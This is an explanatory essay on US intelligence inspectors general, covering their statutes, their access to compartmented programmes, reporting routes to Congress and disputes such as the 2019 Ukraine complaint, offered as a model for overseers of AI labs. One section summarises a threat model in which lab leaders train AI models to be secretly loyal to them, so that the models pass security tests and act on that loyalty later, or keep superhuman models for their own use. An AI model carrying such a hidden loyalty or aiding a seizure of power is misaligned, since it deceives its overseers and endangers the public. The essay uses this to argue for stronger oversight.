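# Inspectors General in United States Intelligence Agencies as a Template for AI Lab Overseers

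## What is an intelligence inspector general, and why consider one for an AI lab?

An inspector general is an official inside a United States government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. Most large federal agencies have one. So do the agencies and offices that do intelligence work, known together as the intelligence community, even though they keep much of their work secret from most of their own employees. An inspector general there can examine secret work but does not answer only to the people who run the agency.

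AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also have secrets to protect and reasons to divide them among small groups of staff. A lab overseer modeled on an intelligence inspector general would be an official or office with access to everything those groups do and a duty to report on it.

### The office's ordinary work

Most of an inspector general's work is routine. An audit checks money and records against accounting standards. An inspection assesses whether a whole unit or programme works and follows the rules. An investigation examines a particular allegation, usually against particular people. Staff complaints, often made through a hotline, prompt many investigations and some audits and inspections.

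The CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI* (1988), a set of papers for a Senate hearing, includes an account by William Webster, then head of the agency, of this division of labour. One staff inspected every part of the CIA in turn. Another completed about two dozen formal investigations a year and handled about 75 smaller inquiries and grievances. The auditors sent their recommendations to the senior manager responsible, who had 60 days to reply. Unresolved disputes went to Webster through the inspector general.

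The work looks much the same today. The intelligence community inspector general covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the whole community. According to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office's hotline received 1,177 new contacts in the six months to the end of March 2026, and the office classed 318 of them as complaints. The office finished 11 investigations and issued five reports with 30 recommendations, on matters such as the Director's financial statements and plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. It also received seven submissions filed as an "urgent concern", the legal category for serious complaints that intelligence employees may take to Congress through the inspector general.

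An inspector general recommends and cannot give orders. At the end of March the same office still had 84 recommendations open.

Inspectors general are taking on more technical subjects. In *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, the Congressional Research Service expects Congress to ask them for more reviews of specialised programmes in new policy areas, in addition to their traditional search for waste, fraud and abuse. AI is already one of these areas. The intelligence community inspector general's discussions with Congress about AI in the Director's office led to several provisions in the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026.

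### Clearances, compartments and being read in

A security clearance records the government's judgement that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level (confidential, secret or top secret). Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still receives a particular secret only if their job requires it. Agencies keep the most sensitive material in compartments, each open only to people individually approved for it, whatever their general clearance. Reading someone in means formally telling them about a compartment and giving them access to it.

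Suppose an agency has recruited an official in a foreign defence ministry. Only the officer who meets him, her supervisor and a handful of others know his name. An analyst with a top secret clearance receives reports based on what he says, but they describe him only as a source with good access. The analyst therefore cannot betray him if she turns out to be a spy, but she also cannot notice if the officer is inventing half the reports and keeping the source's pay.

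That second effect troubled the commission, led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, that President Gerald Ford appointed in 1975 to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States. The Rockefeller Commission's *Internal Controls* explains that CIA directorates generally did not tell each other what they were doing, so very few people could comment on any given activity. Only the head of the agency was in a position to know about all of them. Some sensitive units even reported directly to him, bypassing their own managers. Compartments did help with control in one way, since many activities needed detailed approval from senior people. But the head of the CIA at that time also had to manage the rest of the intelligence community, which left him little time to supervise his own agency from day to day.

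### From an in-house inspector to a statutory one

The CIA had an inspector general from 1 January 1952, but only because the agency's head wanted one, and he also decided the size of the office. The Church Committee (1976), which investigated the intelligence agencies for the U.S. Senate, found that the office had about 15 staff by mid-1954, approval for 29 inspection posts in 1962, 14 inspectors after an economy drive at the end of 1963, and five posts from June 1973. The last cut came when the agency ended regular inspections. According to the deputy inspector general, the agency's leaders believed that the inspectors had already found most of the serious problems.

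Both inquiries found an office with too few people, limited access and little influence. The agency refused to let the inspector general even review the files of Operation CHAOS, its programme of spying on domestic protest movements. In 1957 the office surveyed the division that was giving LSD to unwitting people, but it missed the project and discovered it only in 1963. A programme of opening Americans' mail was split between the Office of Security and the Counterintelligence Staff. Inspectors looked at each half when they surveyed each office, but never examined the programme as a whole.

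Most inspectors were on loan for two or three years from the directorates they inspected and expected to go back. One member of the team that inspected the Counterintelligence Staff had been that staff's deputy chief. A former inspector told the Church Committee that managers too often got recommendations "brushed aside or emasculated", and that reports had begun to include only recommendations the inspector general thought managers would accept.

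In the case of CHAOS, the inspectors probably just needed to see more. But the Rockefeller Commission found that top management had known of virtually all the activities it criticised, and that the inspector general had often been the one to raise them. Only one programme, the drug experiments, ended as a result. The inspector general at the time of the mail opening knew that it was illegal but did not say so to the agency's head because, as he later testified, everybody knew already. Fuller access would have changed nothing in that case, since he already knew and had no one else to tell.

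The commission recommended complete access, a larger staff that included outsiders, and a right for the inspector general to consult an oversight body outside the agency. Congress created a stronger model for other federal agencies with the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Act established the post by statute, so an agency's head could no longer abolish it or decide its purpose. It did not cover the CIA, which kept its in-house inspector.

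That arrangement lasted until the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In November 1987 the congressional committees investigating the affair concluded that the CIA's inspector general had lacked the manpower, resources and tenacity to find key facts that others uncovered. The next year, a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing considered the remedy the majority had proposed, an independent inspector general confirmed by the Senate.

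Webster opposed the bill. His own special counsel had found that the inspector general's office had too few investigators, that they had no formal training in investigation, and that they did not keep verbatim transcripts or signed statements of their interviews. Webster replied that the office had produced, within six weeks, a 40-page report and a chronology that later testimony bore out. He also told the senators that inspectors received special clearances for compartmented work when they needed them, that only the agency's head could exempt a programme from inspection, and that to his knowledge no head ever had. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the Rockefeller Commission's finding, thirteen years earlier, that inspectors were sometimes refused access to sensitive activities under such exemptions.

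According to the CIA's account of its history, Congress created the statutory office in November 1989. Kaiser's *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (1989) identifies the law as the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1990. Radsan's *One Lantern in the Darkest Night* dates the end of the old system to 1990, which fits with Frederick Hitz becoming the first inspector general under the new law in November 1990.

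The president now appointed the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent. Only the president could remove the inspector general, and had to give reasons to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The office gained its own budget and permanent staff. According to Kaiser, it was still weaker than its counterparts under the 1978 Act. For example, it could not issue subpoenas, and the head of the CIA could stop an inquiry on national security grounds but had to explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days.

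After 1989, each inspector general still oversaw only one agency or department, while more and more intelligence work involved several. Congress created the Director's office after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to draw the agencies together, but that office's inspector general had no authority outside it. In 2010 Congress replaced that post with the intelligence community inspector general, who has authority over programmes under the Director anywhere in the community.

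### Twelve inspectors general and a forum

The other agencies kept their own inspectors general when the new post was created. Twelve inspectors general now share responsibility for the 18 organisations in the intelligence community.

| Inspector general of | Intelligence organisations covered |
|---|---|
| The intelligence community | Office of the Director of National Intelligence; also programmes under the Director in the other 17 |
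| CIA | CIA |
| National Security Agency | National Security Agency (intercepted communications) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (maps and imagery) |
| National Reconnaissance Office | National Reconnaissance Office (spy satellites) |
| Department of Defense | Intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force; also the four defence agencies above |
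| Department of Energy | Its intelligence and counterintelligence office |
| Department of Homeland Security | Its intelligence office; Coast Guard intelligence |
| Department of Justice | Intelligence branches of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Department of State | Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| Department of the Treasury | Its intelligence office |

The inspectors general have overlapping remits. A complaint about a satellite programme could fall to the inspector general of the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Department or the intelligence community, and under the law they decide among themselves who handles it.

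The inspectors general meet in the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which the intelligence community inspector general chairs. ODNI's *ICIG Pages* describe the forum as a group that generates ideas on shared problems for the inspectors general to consider and decide on. Its members can run joint projects, tell one another what they are working on, and debate questions of jurisdiction and access. The *Semiannual Report* (2025) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community summarises the activities of the forum's committees and working groups.

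The 2010 law denies the forum any administrative authority over its members, so the chair cannot order the CIA's inspector general to open a case, hand over a file or lend an investigator. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reports that the other inspectors general generally work well with it, subject to their own priorities and resources. In the six months to March 2026, it referred 134 matters to partner offices and took part in five joint investigations. The offices do work together, but a programme that crosses four agencies may still have four inspectors general, each with a reason to leave its oversight to another.

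### Why the question arises for AI labs

An AI lab's most valuable secret is its models' weights, the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without paying to train it. The lab also has unreleased models and training methods that rivals want. A foreign intelligence service might recruit any employee with access to these secrets, or a hacker might take over the employee's account, so a lab that takes theft seriously will divide its work by need-to-know, much as the CIA did.

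Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, and that those others could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do the helpers' work. One danger they describe is that heads of government and military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Two others can begin inside an AI lab. Its leaders could train models to be secretly loyal to those leaders. The models would pass security tests and act on that loyalty only after a government or army had come to depend on them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to models with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy.

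Compartments would make it easier both to give a model a secret loyalty and to keep exclusive use of a powerful model. A secret loyalty has to escape colleagues' notice, and if one team prepares the training data, another runs the training and a third does the testing, each may see only a fragment that looks normal. Anyone who keeps a powerful model to themselves has to give those left out a reason, and security is a respectable one. The head of such a lab would be in roughly the same position as the head of the CIA when the Rockefeller Commission investigated it, as the only person placed to know about everything. But at the lab, the models themselves could do work that once required the cooperation of staff.

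The argument depends on models becoming capable enough to replace those helpers, and it is not evidence that anyone at a lab intends such a thing. It also doesn't show that labs should remove the compartments. Giving thousands of employees access to the weights would increase the number of people who could steal or misuse them, and a government that stole them might have the same ambitions. An overseer is attractive because the lab could keep its compartments while giving someone who does not run the lab access to all of them.

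The CIA's early history suggests what overseeing an AI lab would involve. The overseer would need a complete list of the lab's compartments and access to each one without the consent of the people who run it. Without the list, the overseer couldn't ask to see projects they had never heard of. The mail-opening case shows the risk of inspecting team by team. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, the overseer would have to follow that model from its data through training and testing to its users, and check who was using the strongest unreleased models and for what. This would require staff who can read training code and don't expect to return to the teams they inspect. The overseer would also need someone other than the chief executive to report to, since the chief executive may already know about the problem. Because the overseer would see nearly everything, their office would become one of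 the best places to steal the lab's secrets from, and would need to be guarded accordingly.

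## What is an intelligence inspector general allowed to see?

The intelligence community inspector general's powers come mainly from one section of federal law, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (50 U.S.C. 3033). Congress added it to the *National Security Act of 1947* in October 2010 and has amended it several times since. The section gives the inspector general a right to see almost everything, but few ways to make an agency comply if it refuses.

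### People, records and compartments

The inspector general may question any employee of any intelligence community organisation or its contractors if the office's work requires it. The office can take their statements under oath.

The right to records is nearly as wide, covering all records and other materials that relate to programmes under the Director. The access is "direct", which on an ordinary reading means the inspector general can go straight to whoever holds a file. The inspector general may also enter any place an intelligence organisation occupies, after giving the organisation's head reasonable notice and coordinating with its own inspector general.

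Congress also addressed the most likely excuse for refusing access. Under clause (g)(2)(D), the fact that material is highly classified or is in a compartment is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to keep it from the inspector general. A programme manager therefore cannot refuse a request only because the records are in a compartment and the inspector general is not on the access list. The manager must add the inspector general to the list or find another reason.

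The clause protects "the Inspector General", but auditors and investigators do most of the reading. The inspector general must make sure they hold the right clearances and has the final say on hiring them, but not on security decisions that belong to other officials. A manager could therefore weaken an audit by giving access to the inspector general alone and delaying the auditors' approvals.

### What "in and of itself" leaves open

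Under this phrase, an agency cannot refuse access because of secrecy alone. It can still cite secrecy along with another reason, or cite a reason unrelated to secrecy.

An agency that wants to withhold records from its inspector general might argue that they are irrelevant. The right of access covers only programmes within the inspector general's remit, so a manager at a defence agency could say that a programme belongs to the Secretary of Defense and not to the Director. Or the agency might point to a specific danger. If an investigator's brother works for the company under investigation, the objection is to that investigator and would apply even to an unclassified file. The case is harder if a manager says that a source's life depends on fewer than ten people knowing his name. Protecting a source by limiting who knows his name is an ordinary reason for having a compartment, and the law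 does not settle whether specifying a number makes this a different argument.

The agency might also cite another law to justify withholding information. Separate statutes protect certain kinds of information, such as grand jury evidence, and the compartment clause covers only classification and compartments. The FBI began making this kind of argument against the Justice Department's inspector general in 2010.

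An agency can also delay access to records without refusing it, for example by taking four months to produce each file. Section 3033 entitles the inspector general to "direct and prompt access" to the Director but only "direct access" to records, and it sets no deadline for producing them.

Some room for objection is sensible, because under an absolute rule an agency would have no lawful way to keep a compromised investigator away from a list of spies. But section 3033 names no judge or other outsider to decide whether the extra reason is good enough. In practice the dispute goes to the Director, who may have approved the programme in question.

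Section 3033 also does not require agencies to give the inspector general a list of their compartments, so the office may not know that some exist. The National Security Agency, for example, gave its own inspector general access to its warrantless surveillance programme only after the programme had started.

### Staff who refuse and staff who come forward

If an employee or contractor fails to cooperate, the Director "shall take appropriate administrative actions", which can include firing the person or ending the contract. The Director can also recommend that another official do so, which matters when the person works for an agency the Director does not run. The inspector general cannot punish anyone. The threat of punishment should work well against a stubborn manager whose superiors want the inquiry to succeed, but it does nothing if the Director told the manager to refuse.

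Staff who want to report wrongdoing face a different problem. Suppose an analyst opens a misfiled folder and finds evidence of fraud in a compartment she isn't cleared for. Because she had no authority to see the evidence, passing it on, even to the inspector general, might count as an unauthorised disclosure, and she could lose her clearance or be prosecuted.

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, which became law in December 2024, treats a person's disclosure of classified information to the inspector general as authorised even if that person had no clearance or authority to see it, provided that they otherwise follow the security rules. The disclosure then doesn't violate a secrecy agreement, the regulations on classified information, the criminal law on disclosing communications intelligence, or any other law against unauthorised disclosure of national security information.

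The protection covers telling an investigator about secrets, but doesn't change the rules on storing, handling or removing them. The analyst can describe the folder to an investigator in a secure room, but she still breaks the rules if she takes it home first. The amendment still helps inspectors general learn of unknown compartments, because employees who come across one by accident are the most likely to reveal it. Other clauses forbid reprisals against employees who complain in good faith, and generally stop the inspector general from naming them without their consent.

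### Limits on the office

The inspector general can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to a company or other outsider, and a federal court can enforce it. Government bodies are exempt, so the inspector general has to get their records through "procedures other than by subpoenas", which in practice means asking for them. The inspector general also cannot issue a subpoena on an intelligence agency's behalf, so an agency cannot use the office to collect private records for its own purposes.

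The inspector general reports directly to the Director and works under the Director's "general supervision". The law does not define that phrase, but other clauses show some of what it involves. For instance, the inspector general needs the Director's agreement before asking federal, state or local government bodies for information or help. A federal body that receives such a request has to comply only as far as is practicable and allowed by existing laws and its own regulations. An intelligence agency might claim that this weaker rule covers a demand for its files. The inspector general has the stronger argument, since the direct right to records contains no such exceptions, but a reluctant agency's lawyers could still cite the weaker rule.

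The Director's strongest power, in subsection (f), is to forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish any inquiry. The Director may do this without anyone else's agreement after deciding that it is necessary to protect "vital national security interests of the United States". Within seven days the Director must send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons. The inspector general gets a copy, unless parts of it would endanger intelligence sources or methods, and may send the committees comments.

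The subsection lets the Director stop an inquiry but does not separately let the Director withhold a file from an inquiry that continues. On its plain wording, a Director who wants to withhold a file on national security grounds must prohibit at least part of the inquiry and explain the decision to Congress. That burden gives the Director a reason to refuse informally instead.

Audits could expose an operation while officers are still in danger, so it makes sense for a senior official who answers to Congress to be able to veto an audit. But nothing in subsection (f) stops the Director from vetoing an inquiry into the Director's own office. The safeguard is that the committees find out about a veto. Section 3033 gives them no power to reverse it, so they would have to use their ordinary influence over budgets, hearings and legislation.

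### The CIA's version

The CIA's inspector general works under an older law, 50 U.S.C. 3517 (*Inspector General for Agency*). Congress added subpoena power in 1997. The two laws share much of their wording but differ on several points that affect access.

| | Intelligence community inspector general | CIA inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| People | Any employee or contractor's employee in the intelligence community | Any CIA employee or contractor's employee whose testimony the office needs |
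| Records | All that relate to programmes the office oversees | All that relate to programmes the office oversees |
| Compartments | Not a sufficient reason for refusal "in and of itself" | No equivalent clause |
| Staff who don't cooperate | The Director "shall take" appropriate action | Refusal is "grounds for" action by the head of the CIA |
| Power to block the office | The Director can prohibit inquiries | The head of the CIA can prohibit inquiries and individual subpoenas |
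| Requests to other government bodies | Need the Director's agreement | Have needed no agreement since 2010 |
| Twice-yearly certification | "Whether or not" access was full | "That" access was full |

The missing compartment clause may matter less than it seems, because the CIA's inspector general has direct access to "all records", and compartmented records are still records. But without the clause, a CIA manager can more easily argue that the inspector general should not see them.

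The U.S. Code gives the CIA's inspector general slightly more protection from a veto than it gives the inspector general covered by Section 3033. The head of the CIA may block an inquiry "after the Inspector General has decided" to start, carry out or complete it. This wording, which Section 3033 lacks, seems to prevent the agency's head from declaring whole programmes off limits in advance, as happened under the old in-house system.

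The small difference in wording between the certifications is useful. If an agency shuts the intelligence community's inspector general out of a programme, the inspector general can say so in the ordinary report. The CIA's inspector general has to certify that access was full, and could not honestly do so after a refusal. Omitting the required statement would certainly attract attention, but it is a more awkward way to report a problem.

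### One refusal from start to finish

An invented case shows how the clauses work together. GRANITE is a compartmented programme at a defence intelligence agency, under the Director's authority. A contractor is building its software for sorting intercepted messages. In January an engineer tells the inspector general's hotline that the contractor has faked its test results.

The intelligence community inspector general and the agency's own inspector general must first settle who will investigate. If they can't agree, even with help from the inspectors general's forum, the Director and the agency's head decide. In this case, the two inspectors general quickly agree that the intelligence community inspector general will investigate.

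On 3 February the office asks GRANITE's manager for the test records and invoices. A week later the manager refuses, because the auditors are not in the compartment. The inspector general points to clause (g)(2)(D). The manager now objects instead that the test data include intercepted phone calls, which another law protects. The inspector general answers that the invoices contain no phone calls and asks for those at once. The manager says that lawyers need to review them.

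After notifying the agency's head, the inspector general's auditors can visit GRANITE's offices and question its staff, but they cannot break open a safe. The inspector general can subpoena the contractor for its own invoices and emails, because the contractor is a private company, but cannot subpoena the agency.

On 24 February the inspector general takes the dispute to the Director. If the Director agrees, the manager gets an order to read in the auditors and produce the files. If the manager still refuses, the Director must act or recommend that the agency act, and the manager could lose their job.

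The Director might instead side with the manager without issuing a formal prohibition, perhaps by asking everyone to wait for the lawyers. The inspector general then has an unresolved difference with the Director that affects the office's work, and so must immediately notify the intelligence committees and send them a report. The same duty applies when the inspector general cannot get significant documents "after exhausting all possible alternatives". An inspector general who wanted to avoid a fight could put off reporting for a long time by claiming that some alternative remained.

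The Director could also prohibit the inquiry, in which case the auditors would have to stop work. The Director must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days, and the inspector general can send them comments. Section 3033 gives the inspector general no appeal to a court, so any further pressure has to come from Congress.

The last step happens regardless of what the Director decided. The inspector general reports to the Director every six months, and the report for the period ending 31 March is due by 30 April. In each report, the inspector general must certify whether the office has had "full and direct access" to everything it needed for its work. The Director may add comments but must send the report to the committees within 30 days. The certification would add little in the GRANITE case, since the committees would already know. It is more useful for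 disclosing smaller refusals and delays that never led to a special report.

The certification can cover only what the inspector general knows about. Without the engineer's call in January, the inspector general might never have heard of GRANITE, and could have certified full access in good faith.

### The FBI records dispute

The manager's second excuse, that another law protects the data, has a precedent. For years the FBI routinely gave the Justice Department's inspector general three kinds of sensitive records: grand jury material, intercepted communications, and consumer credit details obtained with national security letters. Grand juries are panels that hear prosecutors' evidence in secret and decide whether to bring charges. National security letters are written demands that the FBI can issue in terrorism and intelligence cases.

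In 2010 the FBI's lawyers argued that the secrecy laws for each kind of record, which carried penalties for violations, applied to the inspector general too. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general for the later part of the dispute, told Federal News Network that no law or policy had changed. "Just the legal position of the FBI changed in 2010," he said. According to *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act*, an account by the advocacy group POGO, the Justice Department and other agencies began to vet and redact sensitive documents before giving them to inspectors general, which caused delays.

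The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave Horowitz's office access to "all records" available to the department and relevant to the office's work. In 2011, the department asked its own Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, whether "all" included records that a more specific law protected. It withdrew the request, then asked again in May 2014.

In July 2015, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* that "all records" did not override the three secrecy laws. It relied on two rules for reading statutes. First, when Congress has taken special care to protect private information, readers should not assume that it meant to remove the protection unless it clearly said so. Second, a specific law normally prevails over a general one. The 1978 Act did not mention grand juries or wiretaps,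 and it lacked a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law", which Congress often uses when it wants one statute to override others.

In most cases the inspector general would still get the records, because the secrecy laws had exceptions for supervising law enforcement. These exceptions would cover a review of whether FBI agents were using wiretaps lawfully, but not a routine financial audit of the unit that ran the wiretaps. Before the inspector general could get grand jury material, a government attorney had to judge that disclosing it would help with the attorney's own criminal law enforcement duties, which could include supervising others.

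The disagreement was mainly about that last requirement. On the day the opinion came out, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2015) responded that it would now need the department's permission to see important information, which would let the department decide what its overseer could read. Horowitz said that Congress had meant "all" literally.

The legal reasoning was conventional, and the secrecy laws protect people outside government, such as witnesses and people whose phones the FBI has tapped. The Office of Legal Counsel called the inspector general's arguments "substantial" and stressed that it was interpreting the law, not recommending a policy. But the result was bad for oversight. The opinion itself described a case in which access had been valuable. On instructions from Congress, the inspector general had reviewed the FBI's use of national security letters and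 found serious problems, and in 2007 the department responded by announcing new audits and closer supervision. An inspector general who needs the department's agreement to read such records is less likely to find similar problems, even if the department usually agrees.

Congress had already tried to fix this through the department's budget. A clause in the 2015 spending law barred the department from using its money to withhold records from the inspector general, except as the 1978 Act allowed. The Office of Legal Counsel found this clause unclear too. Congress passed a new clause the next year, and in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) the office concluded that the department "may (and must)" ignore the three secrecy laws when the inspector general asked for records, but only until the end of the fiscal year.

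The permanent answer was the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which became law that December. It gives inspectors general "timely access" to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a law expressly refers to the inspector general and limits their access. Grand jury material has a special procedure. The Act shifted the burden to the agency, which must now find such a law, whereas previously the inspector general had to show that Congress meant to override a secrecy law. One such law probably survives at the Justice Department, where the Attorney General can stop an inquiry to protect matters such as undercover operations and national security.

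An AI lab could run into the same dispute. Privacy laws and customer contracts restrict access to some of a lab's records, and a charter that promised its overseer "all records" would not settle which rule takes precedence. The lab's lawyers, who work for the people the overseer is supposed to check, would then have to interpret the charter.

The 2016 Act amended the 1978 Act, so it did not settle the question of access for inspectors general who work under separate statutes. The Congressional Research Service counts seven permanent inspectors general in that position. The intelligence community and CIA inspectors general both have their own statutes, and neither access clause contains the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

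Under clause (g)(2)(D), an agency cannot refuse the intelligence community inspector general access to material solely because it is compartmented. A refusal based on a secrecy statute might stand, however. The Office of Legal Counsel has twice concluded, first for grand jury records and then for wiretaps, that secrecy laws were not overridden by a clause in the National Security Act that gave the head of the intelligence community access to "all intelligence related to the national security". The inspector general's right to "all records" is part of the same Act, and a government lawyer could read it the same way.

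## Whom can the inspector general tell when the agency's head is the problem?

An inspector general who finds something wrong has to tell someone with the power to fix it. This is usually the Director, who can give orders that the inspector general cannot. If the Director caused the problem, the report needs to reach the House and Senate intelligence committees, but most routes to them go through the Director.

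### The routes to the committees

The U.S. Code sets out these routes in subsection (k) of section 3033.

| Route | What starts it | Who receives it first | Time limit for reaching the committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly report | The end of March and of September | The Director | 30 days after the Director receives it |
| Report of a flagrant problem | The inspector general learns of the problem | The Director | Seven days after the Director receives it |
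| Report that a committee leader requested | The request | The Director | None |
| Direct notice | An inquiry into a senior official, or a serious obstacle to the office's work | The committees | Immediate |
| Urgent concern complaint | An employee who wants to tell Congress | The inspector general, then the Director | Seven days after the Director receives it |
| Urgent concern, with the employee going to Congress in person | The inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately | The Director, through the inspector general; then the committees, once the Director has given security directions | None |

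If the inspector general discovers an abuse in early October, the committees might not read about it in the twice-yearly report until 30 May. But the inspector general must report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the Director at once, and the Director then has seven days to forward the report to the committees, with any comments.

Direct notice is the only route that avoids the Director altogether. The inspector general must use it when an inquiry focuses on a current or former senior official, which includes the head of any intelligence agency and anyone the president or the Director appointed. The inspector general must also use it when possible crimes by such an official have to go to the Justice Department, when that department decides whether to prosecute, and when the inspector general cannot resolve a dispute with the Director or cannot obtain records.

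The inspector general must therefore report any inquiry into the Director straight to the committees. This requirement depends on there being an inquiry, so an inspector general who looks briefly at an accusation against the Director and closes the file could argue that the duty never arose. Reporting a matter to the Justice Department does not keep it from the Director, because the inspector general must give the Director a copy of every report of a suspected crime, even if the Director is the suspect.

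### The urgent concern procedure

The other routes depend on what the inspector general chooses to investigate, but the urgent concern procedure starts with an employee, a contractor's employee or a former employee who wants to tell Congress about a serious problem. It covers a flagrant abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, and reprisals against someone who reported an urgent concern. It does not cover disagreements about policy.

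The employee submits the complaint in writing, or the inspector general's staff write it down. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and sends the complaint and the finding to the Director. The Director has seven days to forward both to the committees. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days.

Until December 2024, the 14 days started when the inspector general received the complaint. The period now starts when the employee confirms that they intend to report to Congress, so an employee who doesn't know they have to confirm this could wait for a decision that nobody is required to make.

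The employee may tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that they have made a complaint and when they made it, but they may not describe the complaint without going through the rest of the procedure. No court can review what the Director or the inspector general does under that procedure.

A separate section of the U.S. Code covers complaints to the inspectors general of other intelligence agencies. Under that section, an agency head who recognises that they have a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director instead. Section 3033 has no equivalent for complaints about the Director, and copying this procedure would only send those complaints back to the Director.

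### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee filed an urgent concern complaint about a telephone call between President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The employee had not heard the call, but White House officials had told the employee that Trump pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a potential opponent in the 2020 election, and Biden's son.

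Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community inspector general until Trump removed him the following year, took the full 14 days to review the complaint. On 26 August he sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, and reported that he had found it credible and urgent. He also told Maguire that the complainant showed "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate, but did not think this made the allegations less credible.

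Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. His office asked the Justice Department whether he had to. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), dated 3 September, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he did not.

The opinion depended on the definition of an urgent concern, which then required a problem with "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority. Atkinson had reasoned that the Director leads the intelligence agencies' work against foreign interference in elections, and that an official who sought foreign help in an election might be exposed to pressure from foreign intelligence services. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the call was diplomacy, that the president does not belong to the intelligence community, and that nobody had accused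 an intelligence agency of wrongdoing. Because the procedure applies only to urgent concerns, the office concluded that the Director's seven-day deadline had never begun. It said the alleged crime was a matter for the Justice Department, which already had the complaint.

This reading of the definition is quite plausible, since few people would call a president's conversation with another head of state an intelligence activity. But its effect on the procedure was bad, because Maguire and the lawyers he consulted all worked for the president. Together they could overrule the inspector general on a complaint about the president and keep it from Congress, and the ban on judicial review meant that no judge would check their reasoning.

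Atkinson could still tell the committees that the complaint existed. In a letter of 9 September to the leaders of the House committee, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) gave the dates and his findings but left out what the complaint alleged. He added that Maguire was departing from past practice, in which the Director told the inspector general to send complaints to Congress even when they were found not to be urgent concerns.

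Four days later, the Director's general counsel told the committees that the earlier complaints were different because they had concerned the intelligence agencies themselves (ODNI, 2019). The general counsel also argued that the complainant could not go to the committees in person, because that right too depends on the complaint being an urgent concern. The general counsel made a constitutional argument as well. The Obama administration had told Congress in 2010 that a law giving employees "unilateral discretion" to disclose classified information to Congress would be unconstitutional, and President Bill Clinton had expressed a similar reservation when he signed the original whistleblower law in 1998. So presidents of both parties had claimed the final say over which secrets Congress receives, whatever the law said.

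Once the committee knew the complaint existed, it could demand to see it. Congress received it around 25 September, according to Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received* (2019), about three weeks after Atkinson thought it was due. That December, the House impeached Trump over the call, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

Inspectors general across the government objected to the opinion. Their council warned of a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers and asked the Justice Department to reconsider, as Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) reports. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) defended the opinion in a reply on 25 October. The office accepted that the Director might have an interest in foreign election interference, but pointed out that the complainant's information came from White House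 officials and press reports rather than from an intelligence operation.

### The power to decide what is urgent

Congress responded with two amendments in 2022. Since 15 March of that year the inspector general has had "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. A Director who disagrees can say so in comments to the committees but can't withhold the complaint from them on those grounds.

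On 23 December Congress also widened the definition to cover any intelligence activity "of the Federal Government" that is a matter of national security, even if it is not under the Director's authority and does not involve classified information. A lawyer could still argue that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, but under the March amendment the inspector general would decide that.

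The amendments would have removed the main legal ground for withholding the Ukraine complaint. They did not affect the constitutional argument, because if the Constitution gives the president the power in question, Congress cannot remove it by statute. They also left the Director in charge of the next step. And because the inspector general now has sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent, nobody else in the executive branch can correct a wrong decision that it is not, so much more depends on who holds the post.

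### The 2026 criticism of Atkinson

In March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony about the Ukraine complaint. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, published them on 13 April, along with his investigators' interview notes. ODNI's accompanying release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), accuses Atkinson of failing to follow standard procedures and of using the whistleblower process as a political weapon.

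Some of the details are damaging. Atkinson's team interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant and two character references. None had firsthand knowledge of the call. The friend had helped write the January 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which Gabbard calls a hoax, and admitted having to "read between the lines". Atkinson knew from the start that a record of the call existed but never asked for it. The complainant had spoken to Democratic staff on the House committee before filing, but did not say so when investigators asked who else knew.

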